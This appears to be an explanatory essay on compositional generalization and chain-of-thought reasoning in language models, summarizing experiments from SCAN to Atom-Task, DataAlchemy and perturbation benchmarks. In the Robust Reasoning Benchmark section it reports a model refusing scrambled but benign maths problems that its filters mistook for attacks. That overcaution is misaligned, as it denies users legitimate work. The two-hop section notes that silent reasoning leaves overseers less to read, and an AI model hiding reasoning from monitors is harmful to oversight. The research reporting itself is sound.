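Goodale and Mascarenhas tested a version of the network that had trained only on correct answers, without the human errors. They kept the worked examples from Lake and Baroni's main test and changed the instruction. Of 100 random instructions, the network got 51 right however they assigned words to colours, 24 right for only some assignments, and 25 wrong every time. On one instruction it struggled with, which differed only slightly from one it had mastered, the network gave the correct answer for 1,993 of 4,320 assignments. Another 1,045 answers fitted a different but defensible reading of the instruction,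 and the remaining 1,282 fitted no reading.

They also changed the number of repetitions. The network had practised operations that output two to eight circles, and it could learn words for repeating something two to eight times, though less well towards eight. It could not learn a word for "once" or "nine times". New networks trained without any four-circle operations could not reliably learn "four times", despite having practised three and five. Lake and Baroni's participants never saw these variants, so there is no direct comparison with people, but it is hard to believe that an adult who can repeat something three or five times could not repeat it four times.

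As I read the result, meta-learning lets a network use a new word correctly after a single example, provided it has practised that kind of language. Lake and Baroni similarly conclude in their discussion that the method works when practice makes the new episode resemble the old ones.

### More data or more varied data?

Lake and Baroni's 2023 network had only about 1.4 million parameters, or adjustable connection strengths. Large language models have billions, so it matters whether size alone fixes these failures. Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) report in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* that standard networks learned to handle new combinations once the data and the model were large enough, provided the training data sufficiently covered the space of possible tasks. This held for several ways of presenting the task.

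That condition matters a great deal. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) varied the amount and variety of data separately for image models, and found that variety drove success with new combinations. A small translation experiment in Lake and Baroni's first paper is consistent with this. They showed an English-French network the sentence "I am daxy", with an invented adjective, 1,000 times. The network then correctly translated only one of eight other sentences with "daxy", but all eight with "tired", which had appeared in 80 different constructions during training.

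More training data still helps somewhat. *-CFQ* (2020), which extended the CFQ benchmark, found that error rates kept falling as the training data grew, although new combinations remained difficult at every size.

### When swapping known parts is enough

For simple tasks, Chang and colleagues can say exactly how much coverage is enough, because they define a new case as covered if a chain of swaps links it to a training case and each swap is backed by at least *k* shared contexts.

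Imagine a depot where a parcel's colour and shape determine its shelf, and the shelf and the day determine its courier:

courier = g(shelf(colour, shape), day)

A learner sees the parcels, days and couriers, but never the shelves.

| Parcel | Day | Courier | In training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | Monday | Ann | yes |
| Blue square | Monday | Ann | yes |
| Red circle | Tuesday | Raj | yes |
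| Green star | Friday | Lee | yes |
| Blue square | Tuesday | ? | no |
| Green star | Tuesday | ? | no |

The red circle and the blue square went with the same courier on Monday, so the learner can swap one for the other and choose Raj for the blue square on Tuesday. This case is covered for *k* = 1 but not for *k* = 2, because *k* = 2 requires a second day on which both parcels went with the same courier. The green star shares no day with any other parcel, so the learner has nothing to swap it with and can only guess.

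Chang and colleagues built tasks like this from random tables with 50 symbols and trained GPT-2, an early language-model design, on them from scratch. Outside the coverage, its accuracy stayed at chance, about 1 in 50. This doesn't show a flaw in the network, because a random table gives a learner no other information to use.

The network needed about 20,000 training examples to master every new combination of familiar lookups, even though all of them were already covered for *k* = 1 with 5,000. It learned combinations with many shared contexts much sooner than those with few. Chang and colleagues suggest that rare combinations in ordinary text may also be covered in principle but with too little evidence for the model to use.

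They also proved how much data a learner of this kind needs. For *n* symbols, leaving out slower-growing factors, the number of examples must grow roughly as

*n*^*c*, where *c* = 2.5 − 0.5/*k*

In the experiments, *c* was 2.26, so doubling the number of symbols required nearly five times as much data. For three-step tasks, *c* was 2.58, so doubling required about six times as much. Increasing the network from 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters left these growth rates unchanged, so on such tasks a larger model does not make up for having too few combinations in the data.

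There is a further difficulty when one part of the input matters in two places. Suppose some couriers refuse square parcels:

courier = g(shelf(colour, shape), shape, day)

A red circle and a blue square on the same shelf may now go with different couriers, so the learner can safely swap only parcels of the same shape. On a task with this structure, GPT-2 did not reach full accuracy even when trained on most of the possible combinations. After extremely long training it reached 96 percent, but it still had a separate internal representation for each pairing of shelf and shape, rather than a single one for each shelf. A researcher looking for the shelf inside the model would probably miss it, despite the high accuracy.

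Chang and colleagues say that swapping also explains some familiar failures of language models. A model that learns "B is a parent of A" may not infer "A is a child of B", because nothing in the data shows that the two forms are interchangeable.

### Two facts and an unwritten step

Two-hop questions are similar to the depot example. Suppose a language model has learned from one document that Ada works for a certain firm, and from another that the firm is based in Lyon. If someone asks which city Ada's employer is based in and allows only a one-word answer, the model has to recall the firm without writing it out and use it to find the city.

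Boshi Wang and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on facts of this kind in 2024. The networks learned to combine them through grokking, an improvement that arrives long after a network has fitted its training examples perfectly. They could then combine two facts in a new way if each had already appeared in other two-hop examples, but failed if the facts had appeared only separately. Wang's team traced this to where the network stored its facts. It looked up the first in its earlier layers and the second in its later ones, and a fact learned only in isolation was missing from the later layers. (Designs that reuse the same layers can reduce this problem.)

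Mikita Balesni and colleagues tested large pretrained models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, on two-hop questions. They taught the models invented facts, so that no model could have already read the combined answer. Without writing out the middle step, the models failed to combine two invented facts from separate documents, but they could succeed when one fact was invented and the other was something they already knew. Large models can therefore do some two-step reasoning silently, and the failures with invented facts may partly reflect how briefly and artificially the models learned them. When silent reasoning works, the model's text doesn't show the middle step, so an overseer has less reasoning to read as models get better at it.

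Examples of combination matter for larger models too. *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026) further trained three of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters. Training on single steps alone left them barely able to solve two-step problems, and so did adding random two-step examples. With 100 two-step examples that did not reduce to a single step, they solved 17.0, 20.4 and 25.4 percent of new two-step problems within 64 attempts. Larger models did modestly better, but success on three- and four-step problems stayed below 3 percent. These results are more evidence about what training data must contain than about silent reasoning. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a similar dependence on training data in models that reason step by step.

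### Moves that interfere with one another

In SCAN, "jump" adds the same action to the output whatever else the command contains, and the command lists what to do. Qi, Ye and Bian (2026) argue in *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?* that both features make such tests too easy. In their alternative, TranSGrid, a network is given two 6 × 6 boards of digits and must produce a series of moves that turns one into the other. There are ten kinds of move, such as shifting a row or rotating a 2 × 2 block. Each changes several cells, so a later move can undo or disguise an earlier one. Any series that produces the target board counts as correct.

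The researchers trained seven transformers, with 0.96 million to 88 million parameters, on 30 million examples of one to nine moves. The ordinary held-out test used new boards made by the same procedure as the training boards, with up to twelve moves. TranSGrid's own problems included groups of three to five moves that largely cancel out, changing only a few cells. The largest network scored as follows.

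| Test | Solved with one answer | Solved with eight answers allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary held-out test | 79.6% | 80.2% |
| TranSGrid | 55.3% | 61.6% |
| Hardest third of TranSGrid | 15.8% | 21.3% |
| Variant with moves on separate parts of the board | 78.4% | 79.9% |
| Variant with all but the last move supplied | 65.3% | 78.4% |

Solutions in the hardest third take nine to twelve moves, so most of those problems combine unfamiliar patterns with solutions longer than any in training. The middle third is a cleaner test of unfamiliar patterns because its solutions take five to eight moves, lengths that training covered. The largest network solved 54.3 percent of the middle third, and the smallest solved 1.4 percent. Size helped, but even the largest network did far worse than expected from its ordinary test score.

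Qi and colleagues conclude that either simplification brings performance back to roughly the ordinary level. The figures support this for separated moves. Supplying all but the last move nearly closes the gap only when the network may offer eight answers. With one answer, it remains 14 points behind. The variants also don't fully isolate one skill each. Keeping the moves apart removes their interactions, but it also makes each move easier to recognize from the finished board.

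### From small networks to large ones

Because experimenters know everything a small network trained on, they can be certain that "jump twice" was new to it. They can therefore show that a network can score high on a random held-out test and still fail almost completely on a particular kind of new combination, and they can identify which change to the training data removes the failure.

These experiments are a poor guide to how often large models fail. A failure may come from how a network was trained rather than from a limit of its design, as the near-disappearance of the "jump" problem showed. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) gives another example, in which larger networks were better at combining relations but sometimes worse at analogies. Adjusting the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes a network, fixed much of the problem in deeper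 networks.

Large models are also trained on much more varied data. Russin and colleagues suggest that predicting varied text works as a kind of meta-learning, because a model constantly has to use words and patterns that are new to it and appeared only earlier in the passage. If so, large models may have had the practice that Lake and Baroni had to design by hand. The early evidence was mixed. Goodale and Mascarenhas note that GPT-4, a leading model of 2023, scored only 58 percent on the coloured-circle task. GPT-4 is now far out of date, so its score is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

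The dependence on coverage is more likely to carry over than any of the scores, because it concerns the data and has appeared in networks of very different sizes. For instance, a company that trains a model on its own expense records can count how often each combination of role, amount and type of claim occurs. A random sample of past claims would consist mostly of common combinations, so the company would learn more by also testing rare and missing ones separately.

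## When does step-by-step reasoning extend beyond training?

How well a network answers in one go depends on whether its training covered the combination in the problem. Writing out steps could reduce this dependence, because a new problem may consist entirely of familiar steps. Someone who knows how to carry can add 4,738 and 2,594 without having seen that sum before. Experiments on whether this works for language models seem to contradict each other. One model solved 90 percent of string puzzles with nearly twice as many steps as any in its training, while other models, tested on a similar kind of string puzzle, solved none with even one extra step.

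### Reusing one learned step

*Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (Liang, Yuan and Zhou, 2026) analyses a task of *t* steps for which the training data contain only single steps, with no complete solutions and no questions paired with final answers. In each step, the model sees the current text, called the state *z*, and learns to write the next piece of text, Δ*z*. In one example, a model learns to translate English into French and French into German. It can then translate English into German by going through French, although it has never seen an English sentence paired with its German translation.

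At step *i*, the model reads the current state, writes the next piece and appends it:

*z*ᵢ = *z*ᵢ₋₁ followed by Δ*z*ᵢ

The model then applies the same learned predictor to *z*ᵢ, dropping the oldest text to keep the state at a fixed length. The last piece it writes is the answer. The model never has to learn to produce the answer directly from the question.

The answer can be wrong only if some step goes wrong, and the chance that at least one step goes wrong is at most the sum of the chances for each step. A model that errs on 1 percent of steps will therefore get at most 10 percent of ten-step answers wrong. Liang and colleagues express this in terms of loss, which for each token is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. If the model's first choice is wrong, the correct token had a probability of at most one half, so its loss is at least log 2.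 Averaged over a step of *k* tokens, one wrong token costs at least (log 2)/*k*. A step with a low average loss therefore cannot go wrong often, which gives

loss on the final answer ≤ (*B* × *k* / log 2) × (*L*₁ + *L*₂ + … + *L*ₜ)

Here *L*ᵢ is the average loss on step *i*, and *B* is the largest loss the measure allows. The factor in front of the sum is the same for 5 steps as for 500, although the sum usually grows with the number of steps. Liang and colleagues also construct a task in which every step error carries through to the answer, so no general argument can remove the sum.

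Each *L*ᵢ refers to the states that a correct solution passes through in the new task. If the training steps came from somewhat different states, every step adds a further term. Leaving out the terms for limited data, the bound becomes

loss on the final answer ≤ (*B* × *k* / log 2) × [(*Q*₁ + *d*₁) + (*Q*₂ + *d*₂) + … + (*Q*ₜ + *d*ₜ)]

where *Q*ᵢ is the loss on the training version of the step, and *d*ᵢ is the largest gap between the two losses for any predictor the model could have learned. Even a small mismatch can add up over a long chain.

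### Longer chains and missing combinations

Liang and colleagues tested the idea on Atom-Task, a set of puzzles in which a model applies operations such as reversing, rotating or duplicating to strings of six symbols. They trained Qwen3-4B separately on three sets of examples, each with about 5,000 steps in total. They also trained versions that had to answer without written steps. The table gives accuracy on new problems.

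| Training examples | Steps written? | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps | 9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single steps | yes | 91.8% | 63.1% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| Single steps | no | 10.9% | 7.0% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Three-step chains | yes | 99.3% | 95.7% | 88.9% | 79.3% |
| Three-step chains | no | 75.9% | 30.2% | 11.0% | 5.1% |
| Three- and five-step chains | yes | 100% | 97.9% | 94.0% | 90.4% |
| Three- and five-step chains | no | 51.0% | 26.6% | 12.2% | 5.7% |

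Written steps made a large difference to every version. But training on single steps worked much less well than training on short chains with the same total number of steps.

Another test resembles SCAN's "jump" problem. During training, Liang and colleagues showed one operation only by itself, never in a chain. With written steps, accuracy on nine-step problems was still between 67 and 87 percent, depending on the operation. Without them, it stayed below 10 percent for the operations with reported scores. Unlike Lake and Baroni's networks, Qwen3-4B had been pretrained on a great deal of text, so written steps may not fully explain the contrast with SCAN.

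Liang and colleagues report that experiments on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths word problems, support the same conclusion. Atom-Task is stronger evidence that step-by-step reasoning can extend beyond training, because Qwen3's training data may well include many problems like those in GSM8K.

The written steps also have to include the information needed for the next step. In the normal format, each step of an Atom-Task solution lists the current string and the operations still to do. When Liang and colleagues removed this record of the state and left only each operation and its result, average accuracy in the missing-operation test fell only from 96.9 to 95.6 percent on three-step problems, but from 85.4 to 67.6 percent on seven-step problems. In the theory, the next step depends only on the current state, so leaving something out of the state can make the next step impossible to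 determine, as when someone adding a column of numbers forgets to write down the carried 1.

### How errors accumulate

Suppose a model gets each step right 99 percent of the time, its mistakes are independent, and it never corrects them. Its chance of completing 10 steps without a mistake is then 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 percent, and its chance of completing 100 is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. To complete 100 steps without a mistake 90 percent of the time, it would need to get about 99.9 percent of steps right.

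The Atom-Task results are worse than this calculation predicts. The model trained on single steps solved 91.8 percent of three-step problems. At a constant error rate it should have solved about 77 percent of nine-step problems (0.918³), but it solved 22 percent. Its steps evidently became less reliable as the problems got longer, probably because a nine-step problem begins with a list of nine pending operations, whereas in training the list never had more than one. In terms of the bound, *d*ᵢ was probably not zero. The model trained on three-step chains declined less, but it still did worse on nine steps than its three-step score would suggest.

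Checking can make a long chain of steps much more likely to be correct. Suppose the 99-percent model checks each step, notices 90 percent of its mistakes, and redoes those steps with the same 1 percent chance of error. Only about 0.1 percent of steps stay wrong, so the chance of completing 100 steps correctly rises from 37 to about 90 percent. Backtracking helps with mistakes that the check missed. If the model finds a contradiction at step 60, it can go back, correct the mistake at step 12, and continue from there.

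A second reading by the same model works well for slips but not for errors of method. A model that carries only when both digits are 5 or more will get 61 instead of 71 for 47 + 24, however often it repeats the sum. If it subtracts by a sound method, it can find the mistake by checking that 61 − 24 is 37, not 47. A second reading may therefore catch far fewer than 90 percent of the model's mistakes.

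The theory of Liang and colleagues excludes reinforcement learning and search, in which a model may select or refine its solutions. Their bound reasonably describes a model that never revisits its earlier steps, but is perhaps pessimistic for a reasoning model that does.

### A brittle mirage?

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, reached a much bleaker conclusion. They built DataAlchemy, a set of letter puzzles, and trained small GPT-2 networks on it from scratch, so they knew all the training data. A typical problem has four letters and two operations. F1 moves each letter 13 places through the alphabet, and F2 moves the first letter to the end. Given APPL with F1 and then F2, a network should write NCCY as the intermediate step and CCYN as the answer.

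The networks made no errors on pairs of operations they had seen in training. In one test of new pairs, networks trained on F1–F2, F2–F1 and F2–F2 had to apply F1 twice. They wrote the first step correctly every time but got only 0.01 percent of the answers right. Zhao and colleagues found that the networks were following the most similar path from training, F1 then F2.

This failure is easy to understand because every training problem that began with F1 continued with F2, so a network could fit the data without using the second instruction in those cases. F1 had still appeared in both positions, so the test required only weak systematicity in Hadley's sense, which the network did not achieve even with written steps.

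When networks trained only on F1–F2 were asked for F2–F1, they always gave the right answer but the wrong intermediate string. The two operations produce the same result in either order, so solving F1–F2 instead still led to the correct answer. When Zhao and colleagues used two operations whose order does matter, moving the first letter to the end and reversing the string, the networks got nothing right.

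Changes of length were just as damaging. Networks trained on strings of four letters solved no problems with two, three, five or six, and tended to add or drop letters until their working was the usual length. Networks trained on two operations also failed with one or three. Samiei, Marioriyad and colleagues (2025) stress in *Bridging Reasoning to Learning* that these tests measure different things, since a long run of the same letter may need hardly any reasoning, while a short logic puzzle may need a lot. They add that more data cannot settle whether a model handles longer solutions, because a tester can always set a problem that needs more steps than any in training.

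Zhao and colleagues also altered the format of the problems by inserting, deleting or replacing tokens. Accuracy fell when the changes affected the letters or operations, but changes elsewhere in the prompt rarely mattered. This is the weakest of their tests, since replacing a letter with noise removes information that any solver would need.

Two larger pretrained models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-14B, did little better. Both scored 100 percent on familiar pairs, but on new pairs Llama scored 8.5 percent and Qwen scored 0.01 percent. Both also solved every two-operation problem but no one-operation problems. A 14-billion-parameter model can surely rotate four letters once, so the failure on one-operation problems probably shows that narrow training can tie a model very closely to one format.

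In their 2025 preprint, Zhao and colleagues called chain-of-thought reasoning "a brittle mirage that vanishes" outside the training distribution. The conference version, *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2026), kept "brittle mirage" but dropped "that vanishes". The preprint had also described the effectiveness of such reasoning as "bounded" by the gap between training and test, while the conference version described it as "governed" by the nature and degree of that gap. This small revision fits the results better, because some changes in the prompt hardly mattered and others made the reasoning fail.

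### Why the two sets of results differ

Zhao and colleagues prove a bound of their own:

test loss ≤ training loss + Λ × (distance between training and test problems) + a term for limited data

where Λ is a constant that depends on the model and the task. This resembles the bound that Liang and colleagues derive for shifted steps, except that the distance here is between whole problems with their solutions. A nine-step problem can be far from the training data as a whole while each of its steps is close to them. Both bounds are also upper limits. A large distance means that the model might fail, and it is no proof that it will.

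The experiments don't contradict the theory of Liang and colleagues either. A chain can work only if the step errors are small in the states that the new problem produces. In DataAlchemy, the second step of F1–F1 failed almost every time, even though the first was correct. The sum of the step errors was therefore close to one, so the theory did not guarantee that the chain would work.

It is less clear why the models learned reusable steps on Atom-Task but not on DataAlchemy. The variety of the training examples seems a better explanation than pretraining or missing state information. Atom-Task mixed five operations, and the missing-operation test also showed operations by themselves. DataAlchemy often trained on only one to three pairs of operations, always at the same length. Pretraining may have helped Qwen3-4B, but it is unlikely to be the main explanation because the larger Qwen3-14B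 failed on DataAlchemy. DataAlchemy also did not leave out the state, since its intermediate text includes the operation still to do. Neither team varied these factors separately across both tasks, so the effect of training variety still needs a direct test.

A further experiment by Zhao and colleagues is consistent with this. They trained the networks a little more on the new problems, and a share of about 0.015 percent was enough for accuracy to rise quickly. That is roughly 70 examples if the share is of a full set of 456,976 strings. They call such training a patch that slightly widens the range of familiar cases, but 70 examples are very few for learning an operation. For new pairs of known operations, the networks may already have had most of what they needed and lacked only training examples that required reading the second instruction.

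### When a model can see too much

A written chain of thought also gives a model more text in which to find shortcuts. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares ordinary chains with recursive language models, which solve each part of a problem in a separate context. For example, to evaluate add(square(double(2)), 1), keeping only the last digit of each result, a recursive model starts a fresh copy of itself to work out square(double(2)), and that copy starts another for double(2). The innermost copy returns 4, the next squares it and returns 6, and the original adds 1 to get 7. Each copy has the same weights but sees only its own part of the problem. In an ordinary chain, the model can read all of this working in one long text.

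The extra text does little harm on problems like those in training. Yang and colleagues prove that an ordinary transformer can pick out the current part of the problem and apply the same rule to it, though it needs a few more layers and a constant factor more parameters. A standard result in learning theory says that a rule that takes *b* bits to describe and fits *n* random examples has an error rate of at most roughly 0.7*b*/*n*, plus a small term for the chance that the examples are unrepresentative. If the rule for reading the full text is twice as long, the learner may need about twice as much data. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the recursive models learned from fewer examples, but the ordinary ones caught up.

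Step-by-step reasoning can fail on unfamiliar problems. Yang and colleagues analyze a learner that picks the shortest rule that fits its training data, and in a long trace that rule may be a shortcut. For instance, if an earlier result always happened to equal the final answer in training, the model could copy it. If the shortcut is shorter than every rule that fits the data by reading only the current part of the trace, they prove that there is some part it handled correctly in training but gets wrong when that part appears alone. Otherwise, the shortcut would itself work on isolated parts, which contradicts the assumption that it is shorter than every rule that does.

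They trained 6-layer transformers of both kinds on traces of up to 595 tokens and tested them on longer ones.

| Trace length, as a multiple of the training limit | Separate contexts | Full trace visible |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5–1.0 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1.0–1.25 | 99.3% | 79.0% |
| 1.25–1.5 | 99.3% | 24.5% |
| 2.0–2.5 | 98.6% | 10.6% |
| 3.0–5.0 | 92.4% | 10.1% |
| Over 5.0 | 76.4% | 9.7% |

The ordinary models' accuracy soon fell to about one in ten, the same as guessing a digit at random. The recursive models stayed accurate until some of their separate contexts grew longer than any in training.

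Length alone could explain part of this gap, so Yang and colleagues also planted six shortcuts in the training traces and broke them in the test. In one, the parity of the answer's position in the trace revealed the answer. The ordinary models got between 0.3 and 14.7 percent of the test problems right, and 70 to 99 percent of their answers matched what the broken shortcut predicted. The recursive models, which had no access to the shortcut, scored 86 percent or more. The results show that a model may take a shortcut even though it could have represented the right rule. They don't measure how common natural shortcuts are in the training of large models, because the researchers planted these.

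The guarantee for isolation covers only parts of problems that the model has already learned, whatever larger problem they appear in. A context can also contain shortcuts of its own. Isolation also requires someone, or the model itself, to divide the problem sensibly. A bad division could easily give a step too little information, which Liang and colleagues showed to be harmful.

### What reinforcement learning adds

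The models in all these experiments learned by imitating given solutions. Reasoning models also learn by trial and reward, and the tasks they train on matter. A study by He and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B on operations on data structures such as arrays and search trees. One version trained on single operations, such as inserting 4 at position 2 of the list [1, 2, 3], counting from zero, to get [1, 2, 4, 3]. The other trained on sequences of operations, such as following that insertion by deleting position 0 and then inserting 5 at position 1, to get [2, 5, 4, 3]. Both versions were rewarded only for a correct final result. They trained for the same number of steps on problems of length 5 to 10 and were tested on lengths up to 30.

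Training on sequences improved performance on sequences and generally preserved or improved it on single operations, while training on single operations often improved performance on those but did little for sequences. The gap widened when a problem mixed insertions with deletions. It was widest when the model had to work out several branches and merge them, and the performance of the version trained on single operations quickly fell to near zero. Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo-3-7B showed the same asymmetry on mixed sequences, as did Qwen3-4B in a small test on requests that required several software tools.

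He and colleagues explain this with a bound that completes the picture from Liang and colleagues:

chance of failing the long task ≤ *C* × (error rate on single operations)

*C* measures how much more often a situation comes up in long tasks than in single-operation practice. If one situation makes up 1 in 1,000 practice examples but occurs in every long task, a model that gets only that situation wrong scores 99.9 percent on single operations and fails every long task. *C* is at least 1,000 in this case, so the bound allows this failure. Even with the best possible match between practice and use, *C* is at least the number of steps. Single-operation practice may include no situations where several branches are ready at once, and the bound then gives no assurance for tasks that contain them.

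In the other direction, He and colleagues assume that a mistake at the first step always spoils the result. If so, a model that does well on long tasks must also be good at first steps. The assumption fits less well for a model that corrects itself, because it could reach the right result after a bad start.

Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, separated the effects of imitation and reward. They used 24 string functions and 10 ways of passing results between them. They first trained a model to imitate correct solutions to problems that combined three functions, then trained it further with a reward for the correct final string. On new combinations of four functions, accuracy was 4.8 percent after imitation alone. Reward training on single functions raised it to 14.8 percent, and reward training on three-function problems raised it to 42.6 percent.

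In another experiment, reward-based practice improved accuracy most on new combinations of functions. Accuracy rose from 22 to 55 percent on unfamiliar three-function problems, and from 83 to 98 percent on familiar ones. When the solutions the model had earlier learned to imitate left out four of the functions, accuracy on unfamiliar problems rose only from 15 to 36 percent. Imitation seems to teach the model the individual functions, and reward-based practice helps it separate and recombine them.

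Kong and colleagues explain why reward can do this. Suppose 10 percent of a model's attempts reuse an earlier result in a helpful way, and half of those succeed, compared with 5 percent of the other attempts. About 53 percent of the successful attempts then include this reuse, so training on success makes it more common. But training can't reward reuse that the model never tries. This is one reason to cover every function during imitation and keep new combinations for the practice stage, which worked best in their tests.

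He and colleagues also found that models trained with reinforcement learning generalized better to larger problems than models that imitated worked solutions. Imitation may still teach more than templates, since Liang and colleagues' models learned by imitation and went from short chains to long ones. Reinforcement learning also has limits. Kong and colleagues' best model still failed on more than half of the four-function problems, and practice on sequences gave He and colleagues' models only modest gains on tasks that needed unfamiliar skills.

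### Four conditions for going beyond training

Taken together, these results suggest that a chain of thought is likely to stay correct on problems beyond its training when four conditions hold.

1. Each step is familiar in the states where the new problem requires it. High accuracy on isolated steps is not enough, because the long problem may depend on states that were rare in practice.
2. The text in front of the model contains everything that the next step needs, including intermediate results and the work still to do.
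3. The model's answer to a step does not depend on irrelevant text around it. Separate contexts can enforce this, although a model with a full trace may also learn it.
4. The model finds and repairs its mistakes, or makes so few that they remain unlikely over the whole length of the problem.

The first condition has the broadest support because all of these experiments bear on it. The evidence for the second and third comes mostly from small models or artificial tasks, where researchers could remove the state or plant a shortcut. The fourth rests mainly on arithmetic because none of these experiments measured how many mistakes a model catches.

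A company could apply the conditions to a model that processes expense claims. Suppose each claim takes 20 steps, the model gets 99.9 percent of steps right, and its mistakes are independent and go uncorrected. It will process about 98 percent of claims without error. If the company has it process 50 claims in one chain, carrying a running total, the task takes 1,000 steps and the model will complete it without error only about 37 percent of the time. The longer text may also make individual steps less reliable, as it did in Atom-Task. The company would do better to give each claim its own context, pass on only the approved amount, and let an ordinary program calculate the total.

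## Do today's large models fail when familiar problems are altered?

Outsiders rarely know which problems are new to a leading commercial model, so testers alter a problem the model has probably seen and check whether it still answers correctly. Models from 2023 and 2024 often failed these tests. The best 2026 models handle most changes to names, numbers and layout, but they are less reliable when a familiar-looking problem asks for something different.

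### Two kinds of alteration

One kind of alteration keeps the method of solution and changes the surface, such as the names, numbers, wording or conventions. For example, 47 + 28 is 75 in base 10 but 76 in base 9. The procedure is the same except that a column carries at nine instead of ten, so 7 and 8 make one nine with six left over. A model that carries by rule should get both sums right, while one that relies on sums it has seen will tend to answer 75 in base 9 too.

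The other kind of alteration keeps most of the wording but changes the problem. In an old riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday. The solution is that Friday is his horse. If he rides out on Monday instead, there is no puzzle, because Monday is three days after Friday. A model that still brings up the horse is probably responding to the resemblance to the old riddle.

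A lower score on the altered version doesn't prove that a model is pattern-matching, because that version may simply be harder. Most adults would be slower at arithmetic in base 9, and larger numbers give any solver more chances to make a mistake. A higher score can mislead too, since altered problems end up in training text once researchers publish them.

### Multiplying longer numbers

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 got only 59 percent of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right. They then trained the older GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications. It became nearly perfect on new problems of the sizes in its training data but failed on larger ones, even when they trained it to write out the steps. Training far beyond the point where its scores levelled off did not help.

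To find out why, Dziri and colleagues drew each calculation as a graph linking every intermediate number to the numbers it came from. For 7 × 49, the solver works out 7 × 9 = 63, writes 3 and carries 6, then works out 7 × 4 = 28 and adds the 6 to get 34, so the answer is 343. They counted how often pieces of each calculation, with the same numbers, had appeared in training, and found that pieces of correctly solved problems had appeared much more often than pieces of failed ones. This fits pattern-matching, though it is only a correlation. In four-digit by two-digit problems, 82.3 percent of correct answers came with at least one mistake in the written working, so the model could not have reached those answers by following that working exactly.

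Newer models can multiply larger numbers than older ones could, but they still have a limit. According to *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), most models now solve over 90 percent of three-digit multiplications without writing any steps, but even frontier models fail at five-digit ones unless they write some. This limit matters less in practice than it used to, because deployed models often use a software tool for large calculations.

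Some small models still seem to work from partial cues when they must answer directly. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave several of them 16,991 multiplications. Qwen3.5-2B got 56.4 percent right, and its wrong answers were off by only 1.1 percent on average. When it got the tens digit wrong, the digit was still correctly odd or even 92.7 percent of the time, compared with about 44 percent by chance. This looks more like several rough methods combined, as in the heuristics for 47 + 28, than like a failed lookup or a slip in long multiplication. The odd-even pattern did not appear in the Llama and Gemma models tested, so it doesn't hold for models in general.

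### Improbable answers and unfamiliar conventions

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argued in *Embers of Autoregression* that a system trained to predict text should do better when the correct answer is likely text, even on a mechanical task. They asked GPT-4 to decode a simple cipher that shifts every letter a fixed number of places through the alphabet. It succeeded 51 percent of the time when the hidden sentence was probable and 13 percent when it was improbable, although the same rule decodes both. In a 2024 follow-up, they found that o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, did much better than earlier models on rare versions of common tasks but was still more accurate when the answer was probable.

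Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) also required models to decode text by an unusual rule. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, they disguised problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, in 13 ways, such as reversing the letters of every word or writing the text up and down the columns of a grid. They told the models how to undo every disguise except one, which was simple enough to need no explanation. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 lost only 3 percent in accuracy on average and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8 percent, while open models, whose weights anyone can download, lost up to 54 percent.

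Even Gemini's score depended on the direction of the text. On the 2024 problems it scored 99 percent when the text ran back and forth along the rows, but 65 percent when it ran down and up the columns. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52 percent, mostly because it refused to answer. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters wrongly flagged the scrambled text as an attack, so its score is weak evidence about its reasoning. The test also doesn't compare probable with improbable hidden sentences, so the effect that McCoy and colleagues found could persist in models that pass it.

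In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) changed the conventions of 11 tasks. They asked models to add in unfamiliar bases, to predict the output of Python programs if lists were numbered from one instead of zero, and to judge chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped. GPT-4 usually did better than chance but consistently worse than under the normal conventions. Wu and colleagues also asked simpler questions to check whether the model had understood each change, which makes misunderstanding a less likely explanation for the worse performance.

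Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, gave eight open reasoning models additions and multiplications in base 10 and base 7, with up to ten digits and 32 attempts at each. Every model solved every base 10 addition at least once. On average, a model failed all 32 attempts on 40 percent of the base 7 multiplications. Those two results differ in operation as well as base, and the multiplications used so much of the permitted text that some attempts probably ran out of room. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, provides a better indication. On three-digit base 7 additions, it got 8 percent right at the first attempt and 98 percent within 32 attempts. It could evidently carry at seven but usually didn't, even with the rule in its prompt. These results show that the effect persists in smaller models, but the study didn't test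 any of the leading models of late 2026.

### New names and numbers in school problems

The best-known study of this kind, Apple's *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), turned 100 of the grade-school problems in GSM8K into templates and filled each with 50 sets of new names and numbers. Of 25 models, 21 scored higher on the original questions than on a typical set of variants. Changing numbers lowered scores more than changing names. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that models had seen some of the originals in training and were imitating familiar steps instead of reasoning logically. For GPT-4o, though, the difference between originals and variants was negligible.

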